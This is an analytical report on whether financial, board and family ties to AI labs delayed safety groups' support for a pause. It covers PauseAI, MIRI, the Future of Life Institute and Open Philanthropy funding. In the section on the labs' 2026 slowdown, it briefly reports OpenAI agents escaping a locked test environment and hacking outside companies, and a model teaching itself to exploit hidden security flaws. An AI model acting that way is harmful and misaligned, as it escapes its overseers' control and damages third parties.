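# Whether ties to AI labs delayed AI safety organizations' support for a pause or slowdown

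## What would count as lab ties delaying support for a pause?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, funders and research groups that aim to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Since 2023, campaigners have urged a pause, which is a halt to developing more powerful AI systems, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Some campaigners accuse the biggest safety organizations of being slow to support a pause because money, staff and friendships connect them to the companies building those systems. Others attribute the same record to sincere doubts about the policy, views about timing, fear of a political backlash, or the campaign groups' failings.

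The best-known AI companies, which people in the field call labs, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Labs and safety organizations developed alongside each other. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, once led the safety team at OpenAI.

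Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide where money and careers will do the most good. Many of them came to see AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, and the movement supplies much of the AI safety field's money and many of its people.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Campos and Schiff put its grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. Two other organizations come up repeatedly in the dispute. The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 open letter that brought the idea of a pause to public attention. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which the heads of the top labs signed.

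### The campaign groups

Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and that the open letter inspired its name. In an October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would cover models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. The group wanted a treaty among all UN members and an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs. In 2026, PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes made a looser demand in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement.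 PauseAI is building it*, calling for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that would ultimately rest on a binding treaty.

PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It also wants a treaty to pause frontier development, but it tells donors on its donation page, *PauseAI US*, that most of the good it does will likely come from making more moderate measures possible.

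ControlAI, which grew out of the AI startup Conjecture, briefs legislators and runs advertising but does not hold demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Transformer is a newsletter whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence, a prohibition on precursors such as automated AI research, and licenses for advanced development. These demands differ from a pause on all frontier training, and a funder could like one and dislike the other without contradicting itself.

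Stop AI goes furthest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after Elmore expelled them for wanting to hold illegal protests. The group wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

### Four kinds of support

"Supporting a pause" can mean believing a pause would be good, saying so publicly, funding pause advocacy, or endorsing PauseAI as an organization. People in the dispute constantly switch between these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about who was late.

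Holden Karnofsky, who had built up Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking, spent part of 2023 promoting responsible scaling policies, in which labs publicly promise to tie further development to safety measures. That October, in *We're not ready* (2023), he wrote that a number of people had told him it would help if he were explicit about whether he favored a pause, evidently because they could not tell from his conduct. He opened the post by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. What people say publicly can also differ from what they believe when no lab is involved. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference but said she could not act on it without public support.

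Funding is different again, because a donor can want a group's message spread without admiring the people who spread it. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Its grant notice *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended $200,000 for Elmore's group to spread the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe.

Refusing to endorse or fund a group that advocates a pause is weak evidence of someone's view of a pause, since even advocates of a halt withhold endorsement from one another. In 2026 PauseAI publicly broke with PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character. In the comments on the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, Yudkowsky, who has argued for shutting frontier development down, wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties."

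### Pause, slowdown and conditional pause

Slowdowns, pauses and conditional pauses are also different policies. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced pace. Under a conditional pause, a lab or government continues development but commits to stop if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, for example, would have signatory countries agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Under PauseAI's 2024 proposal, training stops first and resumes when someone can guarantee safety. A pause therefore requires the developer to show that a system is safe, while a conditional pause takes effect only after somebody shows that the danger has arrived.

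Much of what people called support for a pause in 2026 was support for something weaker. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026) reports the company's view in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Despite the headline, Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause and left open when to use it. In July, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down should it ever become necessary (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety is collecting signatures, on the site of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, for a statement that does ask for action, but the action is "a global slowdown through international agreements." An organization that signs any of these has changed its position, but not necessarily to the one PauseAI held in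 2023.

### The charge as a counterfactual

Critics claim that without its lab ties, an organization with the same beliefs about how dangerous AI is would have spoken in support of a pause, or funded such support, sooner. The length of the delay is the time between when the organization would have acted without the ties and when it did act. If an organization has never acted, the claim is that it would have done so by now without the ties.

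Put this way, the charge can be true of one kind of support and false of another. A funder's ties might have delayed its grants for years without changing what its staff said in public. The charge can also be false where the ties are strong. If a grantmaker had a spouse at a lab but also sincerely thought a pause would backfire, that doubt alone would have kept them from supporting one, so the tie made no difference. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it does not show what the decision would have been without the conflict.

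The comparison does not hold the organization's opinion of a pause fixed, because ties can change what people believe as well as what they are willing to say. Someone whose friends and income are at a lab may come to find the arguments against a pause more convincing than they are, without noticing the influence. The ties would then have caused the delay even though the person's doubts about a pause were sincere.

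The field has argued over this sort of counterfactual without settling it. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere or a little earlier. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can work out what else should be true if a given explanation is right, then check whether it is.

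### Five explanations and what each predicts

A lab tie is anything that gives a funder or organization something to lose by opposing a lab: shares, grants, expected donations, jobs, access to models, family or friendship. Campos and Schiff raise the possibility that such ties may limit the ability of core organizations to fund work that lab leaders would see as too hostile. If they are right, we should expect people with these ties to favor a pause more in private than in public. We should also expect their public positions to shift when the labs' positions do, since most of the penalty for supporting a slowdown disappears once a lab calls for one.

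On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If lab ties were delaying support for a pause, organizations with ties should have become bolder around then, and changed much more than organizations without them. But the evidence of danger was also changing in those months, which should have moved organizations that had held back out of honest doubt. The timeline in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) includes an unreleased Anthropic model that had taught itself to exploit hidden security flaws, and OpenAI agents that escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

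If organizations were slow to support a pause because they doubted the policy, then people who are equally worried about AI but have no ties to labs should doubt it too. Such people are hard to find, because the field is small and independence is a matter of degree. Even the Future of Life Institute, the main funder of pause campaigns, got its start with $10 million from Elon Musk, who also helped found OpenAI.

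An organization can easily claim afterwards that it was waiting for the right moment to support a pause. If it really was waiting, it could have said beforehand what that moment would look like, so the timing explanation predicts thresholds that were on the record before events met them. An organization that first said in 2026 that 2026 had always been the right time would fail this test. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the capacity to use a political opening has to exist before the opening comes. If so, a funder who expected to want a pause later had reason to fund a movement early, and timing is a better excuse for delaying public support than for delaying funding.

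Fear of a political backlash should keep groups quiet whether or not they have ties to labs. Fournes, who worked in quantitative finance before he led PauseAI, compares them to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with the whole market but not if they lose it alone. People are punished more for being early and wrong than for being conventional and wrong, and in his view this is much of why private concern about AI stays private. A gap between private and public opinion is often the critics' best evidence, but these fears would explain it equally well as lab ties. It would favor the critics only if it were wider among people with ties.

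The remaining explanation is that a funder had a poor opinion of the campaign groups. Goldman relates that after someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb in April 2026, reporters found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. The group said that he was never a member and that it forbids violence. A funder could want a pause but avoid PauseAI because of such incidents. It should then have funded other groups with the same demand, or started one. ControlAI has existed since 2023, and others have followed. Humans in Control, which the organizer Vael Gates founded in January 2026, seeks a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The partners listed for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* in October 2026 include the Women's March and National Nurses United. Each of these alternatives that a funder also turned down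 makes its opinion of PauseAI a weaker explanation.

### The selection problem

Finding that people with lab ties were quieter about a pause would not be enough to show that the ties delayed their support. People choose their ties partly based on what they already believe, so those with ties could well have been quieter even if the ties influenced no one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 safety researchers, 50 think a pause is hopeless and 50 think it could work. Forty of the first group take jobs or grants connected to labs, because working with the labs looks to them like the only way to help. Only ten of the second group do. If everyone says exactly what they believe, 20 percent of the researchers with lab ties and 80 percent of those without will publicly support a pause, even though the ties didn't change what anyone believed or said.

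The numbers are invented, but the pattern has a basis in the field's history. Campos and Schiff describe influence shifting in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around Yudkowsky's institute to a group represented by Amodei, Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano. The newcomers were more hopeful than Yudkowsky's circle about making AI safe, and they thought its abilities would grow gradually. It therefore made sense to them to learn by working on real systems, in or alongside the labs. This kind of optimism is a reason to build ties with a lab and, separately, a reason to think a pause unnecessary. The pessimists had more reason to want the labs stopped, and less to work with them.

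The same event can therefore support opposite readings. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. *The moral critic of the AI industry* records that Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout." But Carlsmith may equally have joined because of views he had held for years.

Better evidence would come from following the same people over time. If someone's public statements softened after a tie formed, or hardened after it ended, while their estimate of the danger stayed the same, selection cannot easily explain the change. Ties that nobody chose for strategic reasons, such as a relative's job or an old shareholding that has become valuable, are also useful. But beliefs and ties can still change together, since someone who loses faith in a lab is likely both to leave it and to speak against it.

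## Which safety organizations backed a pause or slowdown, and when?

Large numbers of people first called publicly for a pause in March 2023. A few months earlier, some people in the field had begun complaining that almost nobody around them would discuss slowing AI down. In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, made that complaint at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022).

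By Grace's account, people who feared extinction agreed that they should not speed AI up, and some thought about coordinated restraint at a later stage, but almost nobody she saw was considering how to slow it down now. She thought this was a double standard, because researchers had spent over a decade on the extremely ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman AI, yet dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as unrealistic. Her first guess was that somebody should "probably" attempt a slowdown, and she cautioned that she could see only part of a large community.

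### Why the field avoided the idea before 2023

Grace collected the reasons people gave her against slowing AI. Three came from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The first was that slowing the most careful developers might let reckless ones take the lead, and the second was that worldwide coordination looked nearly impossible. The third was that campaigning against AI progress would betray the researchers who built AI, many of them friends of the safety community, whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously inside the labs. Others told her that a delay would only postpone disaster by a few years, that regulators would not understand the technology, or that safety research works best shortly before the dangerous system arrives.

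Grace also suspected less respectable motives. She thought that people found it uncomfortable to oppose others' projects, that those who admired technology disliked siding with Luddites, and that some hoped AI would arrive soon enough to extend their own lives. She also thought the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject. She agreed with another writer that the topic was under a "quasi-taboo", but added that the taboo itself needed explaining.

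Friendship with lab researchers is the only item on Grace's list that is clearly a lab tie. She quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Grace answered that many AI researchers also feared a catastrophe, so pushing for caution was a way of cooperating with them. She wrote that if safety people were afraid of how the labs would react, they should call that "we might get punished" and not present it as a duty of loyalty. She added that even if the safety community had to protect its friendships, people outside it could still campaign.

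Grace's essay is useful evidence because she wrote it before PauseAI existed and before anyone had a reputation to defend in this dispute. It shows that relations with the labs were among the reasons people gave for avoiding the subject. But she did not measure how much each reason mattered, and most of them would also apply to people with no ties to the labs.

Grace spent more effort on the arms-race argument, which she thought people accepted too quickly. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes all 10 of the other's units. Building alone gains 9 units and being left behind loses 10, so each player builds whether or not the other does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, compared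 with nothing if neither builds. If the other player is building, a player expects to lose 6 units by joining in and 10 by abstaining. The best move is to copy the other player, which gives both a reason to seek an agreement.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of destruction. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does only when p is below 45 percent, and it is never better when p is above 90 percent. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up. Her point was that the existence of a rival doesn't settle whether to race.

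### The six-month pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, 2023, and the press reported on it a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on March 29. The total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810.

The signatories called on all labs to immediately pause training of any model stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also endorsed a slowdown. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing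 power used for new models, and the signatories said that point had come.

The open letter did not call for a halt to all AI research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would not affect products already on the market. It added that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so signing committed someone only to the text of the letter.

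Several leaders of safety organizations signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* within days. An early copy of the signatory list includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; and Simeon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI. Emma Bluemke of the Centre for the Governance of AI also signed, as did Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, the startup from which ControlAI later grew.

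Three research scientists at DeepMind are on the same list. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her support is no surprise. The other two, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, are listed only as DeepMind researchers. Working for a lab is about as direct a tie as anyone can have, but all three still asked their employer to pause. They may have been unusual, since the list doesn't show who felt unable to sign.

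An individual's signature is not an endorsement by their employer. The Cambridge centre's page, *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, links to an interview in which Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why "he had signed" and to broadcasts in which two colleagues discussed the letter, but the centre did not announce a position there. Still, a director's signature shows that he felt free to speak, which is relevant to the charge that people in his position did not.

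We can infer even less from a group's absence from a list. The group may not have been asked, or its staff may avoid open letters. The organizers of this list also stopped updating it for a time because so many people were trying to sign.

Some people did not sign the letter because they wanted more than a six-month pause. In a TIME article on March 29, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little to solve it." He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every specialized AI chip sold. He was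 willing to see an alliance of countries destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Counting only signatures would miss his support for a pause.

### A warning without a request

Two months later the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that the labs could sign. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported its release on May 30. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director.

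The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk does not call for a pause, a slowdown or any other policy. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that a short statement would open up discussion and publicize how many experts were worried. The heads of the AI labs, whose signatures made the news, probably would not have signed a demand to stop training.

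Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so signing the statement did not imply rejecting the letter. But having two documents let people publicly warn about extinction without calling for a pause. From then on, no one could tell from an organization's warnings about AI whether it supported a pause.

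The center later went further, and by 2026 it was gathering signatures for the #TeamHuman call for a global slowdown. Before that, it had covered the Future of Life Institute's campaign favorably without joining or endorsing it. Its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories of the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and presented the call as building on the center's own 2023 statement.

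### How MIRI came to ask for a shutdown

MIRI has changed its mind openly and given its reasons. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what its makers intend. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, tells this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

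A line of alignment research that began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, according to Nate Soares, who led the institute at the time. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called humanity's position incredibly grim and wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone. The institute still did not campaign for a halt. According to Bourgon, an enforceable world agreement looked so hard to reach that his colleagues had more hope of a technical solution, even though they had made so little progress towards one.

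In 2023 the institute changed its priorities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, so it seemed more plausible to them that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public reaction also surprised them. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. Leading scientists began to talk about extinction, and the heads of the labs signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. That December, the US Senate majority leader opened a forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests to estimate the chance of doom.

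Bourgon announced the institute's new strategy in early 2024. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep reckless actors from getting it. If governments would not agree to a halt, the institute wanted them to build an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

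The institute had just decided to campaign for stopping the labs, but one member recorded a dissent in the announcement. This person expected persuading lab decision makers and building scientific agreement about the risks to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years, which is a case for working with the labs. The member also wanted research to remain a large part of the institute's work.

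MIRI stated its aim more bluntly in its communications strategy of May 29, 2024. It wanted to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" and argued that nothing less would prevent disaster. Stewart had already reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that public communication and policy change had become the top priority, that the communications team was growing, and that a new team would work on the technical side of regulation.

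MIRI backed a halt earlier than most of the field, but Yudkowsky's public call for a shutdown still came more than a year after his bleak assessment. Bourgon attributes the delay to pessimism about politics. This is the organization's own account, but it fits what happened next, since MIRI began to campaign once politicians and the public seemed willing to listen. An organization can therefore believe that extinction is likely and still hold back for years because it thinks a halt is unattainable. Some of the silence that critics blame on lab ties may have the same cause.

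### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

Labs trained more powerful models without the pause that the 2023 letter had demanded. The Future of Life Institute's next large call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, instead asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

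Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22, 2025. Supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute announced that evening that more than 15,000 people had signed on the first day. Later published totals differ. The statement's site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site has listed 134,015.

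Whether backing the 2025 statement counts as support for a pause depends on what would have to stop. The 2023 letter asked labs to stop training anything stronger than a model that already existed. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on systems that nobody had yet built, and it does not specify how close to superintelligence developers may get. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary from the week of the launch, reasonably interprets it to mean that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. The commentary considers public agreement on this worthwhile even without a specific short-term policy. An organization could therefore support the statement while opposing a halt to the next round of models.

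The institute's next initiative, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was broader. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans in late January, and Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced it on March 4. Its 33 principles include the ban on superintelligence, in nearly the same words as in 2025, and others on child safety, monopolies, legal liability and the labeling of chatbots. One would forbid AI systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down, which bears more directly on what labs were building.

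*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories on its site. The people include Bengio, who has signed all four of these public calls, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Because organizations can sign in their own names, the declaration is better evidence of institutional positions than the 2023 letters. It is still weak evidence of support for a pause, since a union or a church might sign mainly for the principles on work or family. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest US union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about workers.

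All four calls came before June 2026, when the labs began calling for slower development. An organization that wanted to support a pause or a ban alongside others had several chances to do so before the labs' calls made it comfortable.

### Dates by organization

The table gives each organization's earliest public support and lists personal statements separately. "None found" means that the organization's own pages on these campaigns contain no such position. "Not checked" means that the organization's own publications have not been searched yet, so it may have taken a position. A dash means that the group asked for a pause or ban from the start, so it had no reason to adopt a weaker policy first.

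| Organization | Slowdown | Conditional pause | Pause | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | None found | March 2023 | Its president and executive director signed the 2023 letter |
| MIRI | None found | Early 2024, as an "off switch" with no stated trigger | Early 2024 | Yudkowsky, March 2023 |
| PauseAI | — | — | May 2023, when it was founded | |
| PauseAI US | — | — | By 2024 | |
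| Stop AI | — | — | 2024, as a permanent ban | |
| ControlAI | Not checked | Not checked | Date not checked; seeks a ban on superintelligence | |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Not checked | Proposed a treaty; date not checked | Not checked | |
| Humans in Control | — | — | January 2026, for AI that people cannot control | |
| Center for AI Safety | By 2026 | None found | None found | Hendrycks signed the extinction statement, which asked for no pause |
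| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | None found | None found | None found | Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the 2023 letter |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Nitzberg signed the 2023 letter |
| SaferAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Campos signed the 2023 letter |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Bluemke signed the 2023 letter |
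| Coefficient Giving | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Karnofsky discussed a pause in October 2023 |

The Future of Life Institute organized the first big call for a pause and has kept asking for stronger limits since. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI exist to make such demands, so none of these four groups was slow. MIRI was slow before 2023, judged by what its own leaders believed, but its best-known researcher called for a shutdown on the day the pause letter reached the press, and the institute adopted that aim within about a year.

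The Center for AI Safety is the clearest case of a delay. It warned in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, but its first known request for a slowdown is the #TeamHuman statement, which it was circulating by 2026. One possible reason for the delay is that it believed all along that a broad warning would achieve more than a demand the labs would refuse.

The university centers and policy groups are harder to judge. The Cambridge centre's page on the letter records no institutional position, but its director was among the first to sign, so calling its leadership slow to speak would be unfair. The same goes for Nitzberg and Campos, whatever their organizations did. Bluemke was one researcher at her centre, so her signature is weak evidence about its leaders.

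The 2023 letters don't show whether Coefficient Giving was slow to support a pause or slowdown, because they collected the names of individuals. The requests for clarity that Karnofsky mentioned in October 2023, seven months after the March letter, suggest only that one person was slow to speak publicly. A funder gives support mostly through grants, so the charge against Coefficient Giving depends much more on what it funded than on what it signed.

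## What ties did safety funders and organizations have to the labs?

Several of the ties to labs that look most striking in 2026 began after the March 2023 pause letter, so they could have kept someone quiet about it only if that person already expected them.

| Tie | Dates | In place in March 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz's and Jaan Tallinn's shares in Anthropic | From 2021; Moskovitz moved his to a nonprofit in 2025 | Yes |
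| Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 | No |
| An Open Philanthropy grantmaker's seat on Anthropic's board | Until 2024 | Yes |
| Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | From 2017 | Yes |
| Joe Carlsmith's job at Anthropic | From November 2025 | No |
| Evaluators' access to unreleased models | By early 2023 | Yes, for a few groups |
| Donations expected from Anthropic's stock market listing | 2026 | No, though one founder had already pledged to give |

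### Shares in Anthropic

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety work. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

A pause would probably lower the value of those shares, because investors are paying for Anthropic's future models as well as its current ones. Even a donor who doesn't care about personal wealth might hesitate to support a pause, since if the share price fell, the donor would have less money to give to every cause they support.

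Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that refusing to invest would change little, because well-known AI founders can easily raise money without him. He also argues that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is when he expects to have the most to give. By this reasoning, his shares work like insurance. Losing money in a pause should not bother him much, because a pause would also reduce the danger he is paying to prevent. The argument is coherent, but the loss may still bother someone with a fortune at stake.

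People in the field saw the conflict of interest early on. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he feared becoming biased in its favor and did not want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn also worried about signaling approval, and he discussed his investment with Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI around the time he made it.

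Tallinn's shares did not stop him from signing the pause letter less than two years after he invested. Tallinn says the Future of Life Institute has followed a broadly similar investment policy. Anyone who thinks Moskovitz's shares held Open Philanthropy back therefore has to explain why Tallinn's shares did not hold him back.

In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit they have not named. A spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The transfer came two years too late to affect their response to the pause letter. If the nonprofit supports the same causes as Coefficient Giving, they also still have a charitable interest in Anthropic's success. It is unclear how much of his stake Tallinn has kept.

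The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was another early shareholder in Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded AI safety work. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so he had no more grants to offer when the pause debate began. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic and that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, with the proceeds going toward repaying customers. Most of the gains for Anthropic's early shareholders came after that sale.

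### Who chooses Tallinn's grants

Tallinn leaves much of the choice of grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to a changing group of independent assessors, who recommend recipients. His stated priorities guide them, but they can, and sometimes do, support applications outside those priorities.

His 2025 round had twelve assessors, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The nine who agreed to be named included MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, whose institute wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier development, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the pause letter.

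In at least one earlier round, the assessors began by voting on the conflicts of interest that each had declared. No assessor could fund a group with which they had a conflict. Grants depended on the assessors who most wanted to fund a group, not on a majority, so a pause campaign could get a grant with one enthusiastic assessor even if most others were skeptical.

Like a recusal, the arrangement keeps Tallinn out of many decisions that his Anthropic shares might bias. But the fund's description of the process does not give that as the reason, and a donor with no conflict of interest might also want experts to choose. The assessors also know whose money they are recommending, so the arrangement cannot fully remove his influence. Still, a donor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to give two leaders of MIRI a say over his grants.

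### Grants and board seats

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board so that Open Philanthropy could help govern the organization. He stayed until 2021.

Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought a safety funder's public support was more useful to OpenAI than the money, and he called the exchange "mutual validation."

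Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board could have discouraged Open Philanthropy from attacking the company, since a board member who wants influence needs the company's leaders to listen. Open Philanthropy no longer had the seat by 2023, but its reputation was still at stake. If it had called for OpenAI to stop training new models, people would have asked why it had helped pay for the earlier ones.

That question would be more awkward if the grant had sped OpenAI up. One participant in the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%".

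A skeptic in the same discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. With those invented numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money about a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. For a lab that already has $300 million, the same $30 million adds only about one percentage point. How much the grant helped or harmed therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI actually had available. Its original backers had promised up to $1 billion.

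Open Philanthropy also had a link to Anthropic's board, and this one was still in place in March 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was a director of Anthropic until 2024. As a director, he had duties to the company, so a grant to a group trying to halt Anthropic's work would have put his two roles in conflict. But seeing a lab from the inside could also have made him more worried about AI.

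### Karnofsky's marriage

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017, the year of the OpenAI grant. She worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic and became its president. Her brother Dario, who co-founded Anthropic with her, is a former housemate of Karnofsky's.

Karnofsky publicly described his conflict of interest on March 22, 2023, the date on the pause letter, in a comment on *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023). His wife had made a pledge, which was not legally binding, to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic shares, but she had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He planned to raise the subject at the start of meetings, and he thought the conflict might prevent him from taking a formal role in setting AI safety standards.

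The sums have since grown much larger. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares, and Pollard values those pledges at $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price. That implies the founders held about $140 billion in total, or an average of $20 billion each, of which $4 billion was not pledged. Amodei's holding may differ from the average.

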